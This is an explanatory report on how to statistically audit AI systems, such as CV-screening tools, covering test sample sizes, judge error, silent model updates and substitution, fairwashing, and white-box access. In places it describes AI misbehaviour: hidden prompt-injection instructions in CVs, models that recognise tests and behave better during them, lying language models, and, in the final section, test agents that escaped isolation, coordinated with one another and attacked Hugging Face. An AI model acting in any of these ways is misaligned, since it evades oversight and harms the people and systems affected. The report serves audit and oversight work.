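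Suppose an auditor submits 300 different CVs containing hidden instructions, and the screening tool ignores the instructions every time. If the tool's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

More generally, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm.

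| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in a service with a million daily uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. A tool that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass 300 tests without a failure 97% of the time, so passing all 300 can't distinguish a very reliable tool from a moderately reliable one. If one test fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the auditor would need roughly 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

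The number of tests an auditor needs depends on how much harm failures would do. At a 1% failure rate, the employer's system would fail on up to 200 applicants a year if all 20,000 hid instructions in their CVs, and very few do. For a health service with a million daily users, the same rate would be alarming. Kaur argues that for the rarest and most serious harms, no feasible number of tests without a failure is informative, so the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

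The tests must also be independent. Running three CVs 100 times each gives 300 results, but an auditor learns little about a fourth CV from them. Running every input only once can miss failures too, because a system that varies its answers may fail on the second attempt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses when each prompt was repeated 100 times, even at the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. A sensible plan would use many different inputs and repeat some of them.

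Auditors also have to define a failure before they can measure how often it happens. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, while another was almost never incoherent but failed to refuse harmful requests 14.1% of the time. How the two models compare depends on whether incoherence counts as a safety failure.

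An auditor testing an agent must decide whether to count steps or whole tasks. If an agent makes a serious error in one step out of 1,000 and a task takes 50 steps, about 5% of tasks will contain a serious error, assuming errors are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that test runs without failures can put an upper limit on an agent's risk over a long deployment only if the auditor has a model of how much harm failures cause.

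### Comparing two groups

Sampling error causes as much trouble when an auditor compares groups. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The difference is 10 percentage points and the impact ratio is exactly 0.80. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.07

and the margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 4-point advantage for women to a 24-point advantage for men.

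To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.10² ≈ 385

applicants in each group. Detecting a 5-point gap, between 50% and 45%, would take about 1,560 per group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

Matched pairs greatly reduce these numbers because differences between applicants no longer add noise. If about half of all applicants passed, an auditor would need roughly 8,700 unrelated applicants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2.1-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo. About 1,000 matched pairs would be enough if the outcomes within pairs differed as often as they did in Gao and colleagues' study.

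When a test finds no significant difference, the reason is often that the test was too small to detect one. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on ChatGPT Health's advice, but they acknowledge that their data are consistent with a rate of dangerous errors anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. Conversely, when an auditor makes many comparisons, as New York City's law requires, some differences will look significant by chance.

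### Inputs that resemble real use

This arithmetic assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the system will receive, which auditors can rarely arrange. If all 30,000 clean tests used CVs in English, the bound of 1 in 10,000 would not apply to CVs in Polish.

To draw a random sample, an auditor needs a complete list of cases. The employer has one if it logged every application, but an outside researcher usually has to take whatever is accessible. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doing Audits Right?* that posts collected from a platform after moderation leave out everything moderators have already removed. An auditor could use such a sample to study what users see, but not to check whether the removals were justified. The EU's rules for platform audits require auditors to justify their sampling method and sample size, which at least lets readers look for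 such gaps.

An auditor who tests a system with simplified inputs can miss a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias from models in simple hiring tests. When the researchers added details of the kind found in real employers' instructions, such as a company's name, its description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups.

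Conversations are harder to sample than CVs because each message depends on the ones before it. If a user could reply in ten ways at each of five turns, there would be 100,000 possible conversations, and many people talk to chatbots for much longer. A service that remembers its users multiplies the possibilities, since it may answer the same question differently for different people. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it after its release, which nobody can sample in advance.

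Connected tools add the contents of other systems to the input. An agent may wrongly reject an applicant because of an old record in the recruitment database or an unusual reply to an email. An auditor could build a copy of those systems and fill it with invented records, but would need to know which unusual records occur in practice.

### Judging the answers

Auditors can easily count scores above 70, but someone has to decide whether a summary or a piece of medical advice is acceptable. Judging 30,000 answers at two minutes each would take a person 1,000 hours, so auditors often use another language model as the judge.

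An imperfect judge distorts the failure rate, sometimes badly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the error in terms of two quantities, sensitivity (the share of true positives the judge recognises) and specificity (the share of true negatives). Suppose 1% of the screening tool's summaries contain a serious error, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good summaries. The auditor would then observe a failure rate of

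0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

which is almost three times the true rate. Most of the flagged summaries would be fine.

The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate from the observed rate and dividing by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. But someone must first measure the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate by comparing its decisions with human ones. If the judge flagged 4 of 200 summaries that people had found good, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 2%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. If it were 2.9% or more, false alarms alone would account for the entire observed rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the human-checked sample is small, and can introduce bias when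 the sample doesn't resemble the answers under test.

The human decisions also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that an auditor who treats them as the truth measures how well the judge agrees with the people, including where the people are wrong. Two members of the TikTok team separately checked 113 of the model's classifications and agreed with its label for the type of advertising in 90% and 88% of cases. That level of agreement is high enough to establish a gap of 80 points between groups, but not a failure rate of 1%.

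A clean result is also weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. If a judge catches only 70% of failures and reports none in 300 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (0.7 × 300), or about 1.4% instead of 1%.

### Permission, cost and the wrong system

Many services limit how many requests an account can make. At 1,000 a day, 30,000 tests would take a month, and the vendor might change the model in that time. Platforms also try to detect and ban automated accounts. The TikTok researchers had to simulate a realistic browser and location, pay for computers that could analyse videos as they appeared, and monitor the accounts constantly. They say these demands are why they covered so few topics and only one country. In their earlier paper, Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are often artificial and hard to replicate.

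Creating fake accounts may also break a platform's terms of service. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits such accounts for research on systemic risks, but a platform could dispute that because the article concerns researchers' access to public data. The article does not cover hiring software, but an auditor with a contract with the employer can get written permission. The vendor may need to agree too.

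The most serious practical problem is that outsiders often test a different system from the one in use. Gao and colleagues sent their own instructions directly to fourteen models and asked for a one-word reply. Their results apply to those models, but no employer uses exactly that set-up. The imaginary employer's instructions, conversion software, cut-off and recruiters could each create or remove a gap between groups.

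Submitting fictitious applications through the employer's portal would test the whole system, but it would also waste recruiters' time and add fake applicants to the employer's records. Software that detects duplicates might also reject the second CV in every pair. It would be better for the employer to give the auditor a copy of the system with the same instructions and cut-off but with the emails turned off. The auditor would still need to confirm that the copy matches the live system and to study the recruiters' decisions separately.

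### What one failure can refute

Outside tests need little cooperation from the companies involved. Gao and colleagues tested models from eight developers through commercial services that anyone can pay to use. The TikTok team gathered evidence about advertising to minors using only six accounts over ten days. Such tests also directly measure what a system does to people.

An auditor can disprove a claim that a system never fails in a particular way by confirming one such failure, although even thousands of clean tests could not prove the claim. If the vendor claims that hidden text cannot raise a CV's score, the auditor needs only one CV whose score reliably rises from 40 to 95 when someone adds a hidden sentence. The auditor should repeat the test and keep a full record so that the vendor can't dismiss the result as an accident.

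A claim about a rate is harder to refute. If the vendor claims that hidden text succeeds less than 1% of the time, one success in 520 attempts supports the claim. By Kaur's formula, that result multiplies the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about seven, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five successes.

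## Is the system that was tested the same as the one in use?

Even a sound test may not describe the system that applicants face. One success in 520 attempts shows an auditor how the tool behaved during those attempts, but the employer may go on using it for months. In that time, the vendor may change the tool, or the service may run a different model from the one it names. The vendor may also have given the auditor answers that do not reflect real use, or the model may have detected the test and behaved unusually well.

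### Changes after the test

A tool's results can change even if the tool stays the same. Suppose it passes 50% of applicants for office jobs and 20% for warehouse jobs, whatever their sex. In the year of the audit, men and women each split evenly between the two kinds of job, so 35% of both pass and the impact ratio is 1. The next year, 80% of the women apply for warehouse jobs while the men apply as before, so 26% of women pass and the ratio falls to 0.74.

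Vendors' updates are harder for an employer to see. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how long an audit result lasts. The study asked models from five companies whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. It began with four models in September 2025. A year later, only one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name through the same service.

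Facchini requested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in 2025 and 2026, with an identical prompt. On average, the model offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Together, the study's nine effects changed by more than chance would easily explain, but no single effect did under the strictest test. Facchini also had no record of which version OpenAI's servers had reported in 2025. The results are moderate evidence that the model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same.

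A larger shift occurred in only five weeks, between September and October 2026, when the advantage that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite graduates rose by about €34,000, from about €37,000. This result passed the strict test. Three other models showed no reliable change over the same weeks. Facchini could not determine why Claude's answers changed.

When a provider replaces a model, a bias can also move to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them about €30,400 more when it invested. Its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement. Still, every model favoured elite graduates every time Facchini tested it on the original pitch, so a finding that a bias exists may stay true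 for longer than an estimate of its size.

Updates can also make a model stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version updates it examined changed how severely the models graded essays. Newer versions did not consistently grade better. Agreement with the reference grades rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 but fell from 4.5 to 4.6. If the employer's vendor made a similar update and the cut-off stayed at 70, the tool could reject many more people without anyone having decided that it should.

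Sometimes the change affects only some users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked Grok 4, a model from xAI, to score a piece of pseudo-science. In October 2025 the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71, although xAI had documented no new version. The average through the programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses, was 24.8 both times. An auditor who had tested only the API would have missed the change.

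Providers promise little notice of such changes. Facchini read the policies and contracts of six companies and found stated notice periods of up to six months for retiring a generally available model. Google stated none for its stable versions. No contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral promised six months' notice but gave three months for the models in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. New York City lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, which is longer than any of these notice periods.

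### Telling a change from ordinary variation

A model's answers vary even without an update, so an auditor who sees different results in March and September cannot immediately attribute the difference to one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) separated ordinary variation from the effect of updates by running each version of three models twice on the same items and comparing which items came in the top 30%. With Google's Gemma, repeating the old version changed 24% of the top group and repeating the new one changed 11%. Switching from old to new changed 35 percentage points more than the average of those two figures, so most of the difference came from the update. With Mistral's model, repeating the old version changed 38% of the top group, so ordinary variation explained much of the apparent change between versions.

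The employer's auditor should therefore run every test at least twice on the same day and keep all the results. Without the repeat, a later auditor who got different results could not tell how much of the difference was due to the vendor.

### A different model from the one named

Large models are expensive to run, so a service has an incentive to use a smaller model than the one it names, or a compressed copy that stores the parameters less precisely. Some substitutions are public. Facchini notes that since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would see only that the old name still worked.

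Some differences between the tested system and the one in use look deceptive. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 connections to models offered by "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The researchers compared each connection's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven failed the check and another three deviated substantially. If an employer's vendor buys access from such a reseller, the employer could have an audit report about one model while a different model rejects its applicants.

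Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a more general test. The auditor sends about 25 prompts, ten times each on average, to the service and to a reference copy of the model. The auditor then takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both contain the same piece of text. If the service runs the reference model, a response from the service should match a reference response about as closely as two reference responses match each other. The test statistic is

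(average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the service's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose the averages are 12, 14 and 11 matches in responses of 50 positions. The statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. To see whether chance could produce a 4, the auditor shuffles the responses between the two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 8 of the 1,000 shuffles give 4 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the two sets probably come from different models or settings.

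In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some of the flagged services differed from Meta's model as much as a different model would. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the researchers disclose this and state that the company did not see the results before publication.

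*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate, when a compressed model supplied only a fifth of the responses. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed copy were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks barely separated the two either. One Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. An auditor who required identical text would flag every commercial service, honest or not, because the services' output never exactly matched that of the researchers' own copies of the models, even with random word choice turned off.

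An auditor also needs a reference copy of the model. Meta publishes its models' parameters, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep those of their leading models private, so an auditor can compare their services' answers only with earlier answers from the same service. That comparison can reveal a change but cannot show that the service ran the named model in the first place. The employer's tool is even harder to check, because the vendor's standing instructions would make its answers differ from the bare model's even if the vendor were honest.

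### Answers that do not reflect real use

The tests so far rely on the auditor seeing what the service really produces. Researchers use "fairwashing" to mean manipulating audit evidence so that a model looks fairer than it is. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work showing that an audited party can do this strategically, and conclude that auditors should check whether the evidence is faithful to the model before using it.

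Outputs alone may not expose fairwashing. Suppose a vendor gives the auditor 1,000 false scores in which men and women pass at the same rate. An honest vendor with a fair tool could supply the same table, so the auditor cannot tell the two vendors apart by analysing the table. The tool's stated reasons for its scores have the same weakness.

The auditor needs a second source that the vendor does not control, such as the employer's log, if it is complete and unaltered. If 5% of the answers the vendor supplied differed from those in the log, the auditor would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by checking about 60 at random. The auditor has to compare the original scores, because a new run could give different ones for innocent reasons. Goyal and colleagues found in experiments that access to a model's internals can also help detect manipulated answers.

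The employer can also mislead an auditor by choosing which applications to hand over or by reconfiguring the tool before the test. The auditor may then get genuine answers from the vendor but learn little about ordinary use. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the full log and check the instructions and cut-off in force at the time.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the case as a warning about benchmarks. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model might learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. Goyal and colleagues call such models "eval-aware".

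Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by giving a model a mixture of tests and real conversations and asking how likely each is to be a test. The AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. It doesn't measure whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model with a high score could still treat applicants the same way in tests and in real use, while one with a moderate score could behave very differently in the few tests it does recognise.

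The risk of being misled is greatest when a model passes every test. By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. If the model recognised 270 of those tests and was careful in them only because it recognised them, only the other 30 would be informative, and the upper bound would be about 10%. The auditor would usually not know which 30 they were.

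An auditor can test whether recognition affects behaviour by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in their apparent purpose. For example, the auditor could present the same coding tasks once as safety research and once as ordinary product work, then compare how many the model completes each time. This could reveal a difference that would be hard to notice in either set alone.

A gap would show that the model's behaviour depends on the stated purpose of the work, though not necessarily that it detected a test. The same design would work for the employer's tool. An auditor could submit the same CVs twice, once in a batch labelled as a fairness evaluation and once among ordinary applications. A difference in the impact ratio would be strong evidence that labelled tests give misleading results. If there were no difference, the model might treat CVs the same way in tests and in ordinary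 use, or it might have detected that the CVs were artificial both times. Lightly altered real applications are therefore better test material than invented ones.

### Remedies and their costs

No remedy covers all four problems, and the two that could prove which model ran depend on the provider.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Can the employer use it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version names | Announced changes of model | Yes, if the vendor passes the name on |
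| Repeating a small test | Changes that affect the tool's scores | Yes |
| Monitoring live results | Changes in the tool or the applicants | Yes |
| Unannounced tests | Answers prepared for an auditor | Yes, if its contract allows them |
| Hardware attestation | Which model and software ran | Only if the provider offers it |
| Cryptographic proof | Which model produced an answer | Not at a practical speed |

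Providers can easily give a model a version name, but customers have to trust that the name is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented names that customers could fix to one version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. A general product name is even less useful for identifying a model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months.

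An employer with enough technical staff can avoid the vendor's updates by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a downloaded copy is fixed by definition. The employer would have to pay for the hardware, and its staff could still change the instructions or the software around the model.

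#### Testing again after a change

Most employers will keep buying their tools and will need a rule for when to repeat a test. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose changes or re-evaluate the model in three cases: a marked change in the model's abilities or refusals, a measurable drift in its answers, and a change to a component such as the standing instructions or a filter. An employer can likewise repeat its tests whenever the vendor announces an update or the employer's own staff edit the scoring instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) suggests keeping sets of tests for the risks that matter in a particular application and sending an update for review if it fails them. This works best if the vendor lets customers try the new version before switching them to it.

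Detecting unannounced updates requires regular checks, which can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) and recorded the probabilities returned for the first piece of the reply. They detected 37 suspected changes in just over four months. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the model equality test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large gateway service returned these probabilities.

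In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the text of the reply. They look for inputs to which a model is almost equally likely to give two different first words. Even a slight change to the model can then make one of the two words stop appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the provider had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

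An auditor can't use either method to find out what changed or whether it matters. A harmless adjustment to the servers could trigger an alarm, while a change that affects only how the model treats long CVs might not. An auditor who sees an alarm has reason to run a fuller test, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that nothing relevant has changed.

The employer could apply the same idea to its own tool. It would choose 20 old CVs that each score close enough to 70 to pass about half the time, and run each one three times a week. About 30 of the 60 weekly runs should pass. Fewer than 20 or more than 40 passes would occur by chance in less than one week in a hundred, so such a result would justify a full re-test. The check would add 3,120 runs a year, about 16% of the tool's current 20,000. It would miss an update that raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same amount,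 so the employer should also include some matched pairs.

#### Monitoring as a form of audit

Vadlamani and colleagues propose auditing a system in use by continually estimating the risk that it is violating a stated requirement. For the employer, the requirement might be an impact ratio of at least 0.80, estimated using data from its real applicants. This would catch a change in who applies, which a fixed set of test CVs would not.

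Monthly figures are noisy, though. With about 830 men and 830 women a month and pass rates of 40% and 28%, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The employer could not distinguish a month-to-month change in the gap from chance unless it exceeded about 6 points. An employer that tests for a change every month at the usual 5% significance level also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Using a level of about 0.4% a month would reduce that chance to 5%, but the employer would then detect only larger changes.

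Monitoring by the employer's own staff isn't an independent audit, but an auditor can build on it by checking that the calculations are right, that nobody removed months with bad results, and that each alarm led to an investigation. The employer should not leave all the monitoring to the vendor, because even a provider can miss a fault in its own service. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recall that bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to one model.

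#### Unannounced tests

If the employer mixes test CVs with ordinary applications and sends them through its usual account, the vendor has less opportunity to prepare special answers and the model's input contains fewer signs of a test. The employer has to keep the test CVs out of its recruitment records and should remove personal details from any based on real applicants. It should also vary the test CVs, because a vendor could learn to recognise a fixed set.

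Contracts may restrict testing. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined either restrict benchmarking or restrict competitive uses of their models so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. The employer should ask its vendor for written permission to test at any time without notice, and make sure that the vendor's own supplier also allows this.

#### Proof of which model ran

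Hardware can provide stronger evidence than a version name. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that protects the software and data inside it from outside interference. It can issue a signed record, called an attestation, of what is running there. A customer can compare this record with the published fingerprint of an approved model. Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor. The protection slowed text generation by about 15% when the system handled a single request and by about 3% when it handled 64 at once.

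Those drawbacks seem acceptable for a screening tool, but the provider has to adopt the attestation system and publish a reference to compare the attestation with. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. An attestation would show whether the vendor had swapped the model, and could cover the model's standing instructions if the vendor included them in the record. It would not show whether the model recognises when it is being tested or whether its scores are fair.

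Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, would let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's parameters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to generate one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At five minutes each, proofs for the employer's 20,000 applications would take about 69 days of continuous computing.

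## How much does access to a system's internals and its developer's records add?

Even with proof of which model ran, the employer's auditor would not know how that model arrives at its scores. To find out, the auditor could ask for white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and internal computations, or for the vendor's records of how it built and tested the tool. In 2024 researchers mostly argued about how much such access adds. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues measured how much white-box access adds on three audit tasks, and the result was different for each.

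### The argument that black-box access is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues compared this to evaluating software without reading its source code.

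Part of Casper and colleagues' case concerns attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and choose the changes that move the output towards a failure, while an auditor with black-box access has to search by trial and error. The advantage is clearest for images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Auditors without access to internals can also develop attacks on an open-source model and then try them on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

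Auditors with deeper access can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to suppress harmful abilities, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can bring those abilities back. Auditors can fine-tune the model to find out what it could do if someone stole it or if the developer let customers adapt it.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that internals can provide evidence that a failure will not happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adjusts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but white-box access also allows them to train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, although a classifier can also fail because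 it is too weak. This method would rarely help with the screening tool, because a language model given a CV with a name on it probably does represent the applicant's sex. The auditor would still have to find out whether that affects the score.

Cen and Alur reached a more modest conclusion in the same year, that black-box access is the minimum and auditors need more only where the audit's question requires it. In their view, auditors often don't need full access to the development process, because those who audit many systems can't tailor a procedure to each one. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots, so the two papers partly agree. Both papers relied on reasoning and examples, and neither measured how much more access improves an audit.

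A 2025 exercise cited by Goyal and colleagues came closer to measuring the benefit of this access. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while a team with only black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both the parameters and the data, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

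### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources. The first was access, from a model's final answer alone to its internal layers. (A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which does a calculation on the numbers from the one before.) The second was the number of queries the auditor could make. The third was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit. For each combination of resources, they trained a probe 64 times and measured how well it did on cases it had not seen.

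| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's task | Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | Detect when a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
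| Queries available | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Most useful resource | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, going from the fewest queries to the most cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

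The employer's auditor can accurately measure the gap between men's and women's selection rates without seeing inside the vendor's model, because the employer's records cover enough people. With only 50 men and 50 women, and both selection rates near one half, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.10. The records cover 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with selection rates of 40% and 28%, so the standard error is about 0.01.

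The results for manipulated answers were almost the reverse. The imaginary developer in this task answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite prediction. When the probe was given only the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show which input produced it. Adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last internal layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05, probably because the layer nearest the input retains the most information about it.

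Those gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69, so even a probe with full access was often wrong. The developer in the experiment also handed over genuine internal data for the substituted input. A real developer could try to fake that data too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer. Checking the vendor's answers against a complete log is still the simpler defence for the employer's auditor.

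The third task used real language models. The researchers took transcripts in which a system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

| Internal layers | Transcripts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
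| None | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One | 100 | 0.92 |
| One | 3,000 | 0.98 |

A probe with one internal layer thus did slightly better than one with no layers and thirty times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The benefit varied by model, however. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a Mistral model, and full access raised Gemma's score by 0.08 and Mistral's by 0.21. With the Mistral model, more transcripts could also make up for the missing layers. A law requiring the same level of access for every model could therefore demand too much for some and too little for others.

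With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but 0.67 on new kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. In one setting, where models under pressure chose a different answer from their usual one, scores for two of the models fell to about 0.5. Training on more transcripts often made probes worse at detecting new kinds of lie. They had probably learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive, which other lies lack. An auditor using a lie detector therefore needs to know which kinds of lie it was tested on.

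The first two tasks are weak evidence about commercial AI, because the classifiers were synthetic, took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters each. Some of the published charts also show the best of the 64 runs. This makes the probes look better than they would in a real audit, because the auditor would not know which run was best. A better method, though, might achieve more with the same resources. The broad pattern is still believable because it follows from the tasks. An auditor who wants to know how a model affects groups of people needs many outputs, and one who suspects that the outputs are false needs something else to compare them with.

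### What the developer's records reveal

Goyal and colleagues left out documents, logs and interviews, although they say their method could include them. No experiment of this kind has yet measured how much such records add, but some facts appear only in them. For example, an auditor can't tell from the screening tool's parameters whether the vendor found a penalty for career breaks in its own tests and sold the tool anyway.

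Casper and colleagues give several examples. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, an auditor who knows this can look for the biases that group might have passed on. Auditors who read the results of a developer's internal tests can spend their time on what those tests left out. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

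Records also show how a company makes decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors of leading developers read incident reports, risk assessments and meeting notes, and rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. Interviews can reveal where practice departs from policy. The proposal also warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved product and misses a riskier one. A developer may run internal research models with fewer safeguards than its public chatbot, and an auditor who tests only the chatbot will not discover those models.

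The developer writes these records and chooses which ones to hand over, which weakens them as evidence. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking for every record that meets a simple rule, such as all bias tests from one year, and then checking other records for signs that any are missing.

### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark that required them to exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR,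 a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as whether the agents had tried to conceal what they did. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The three could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

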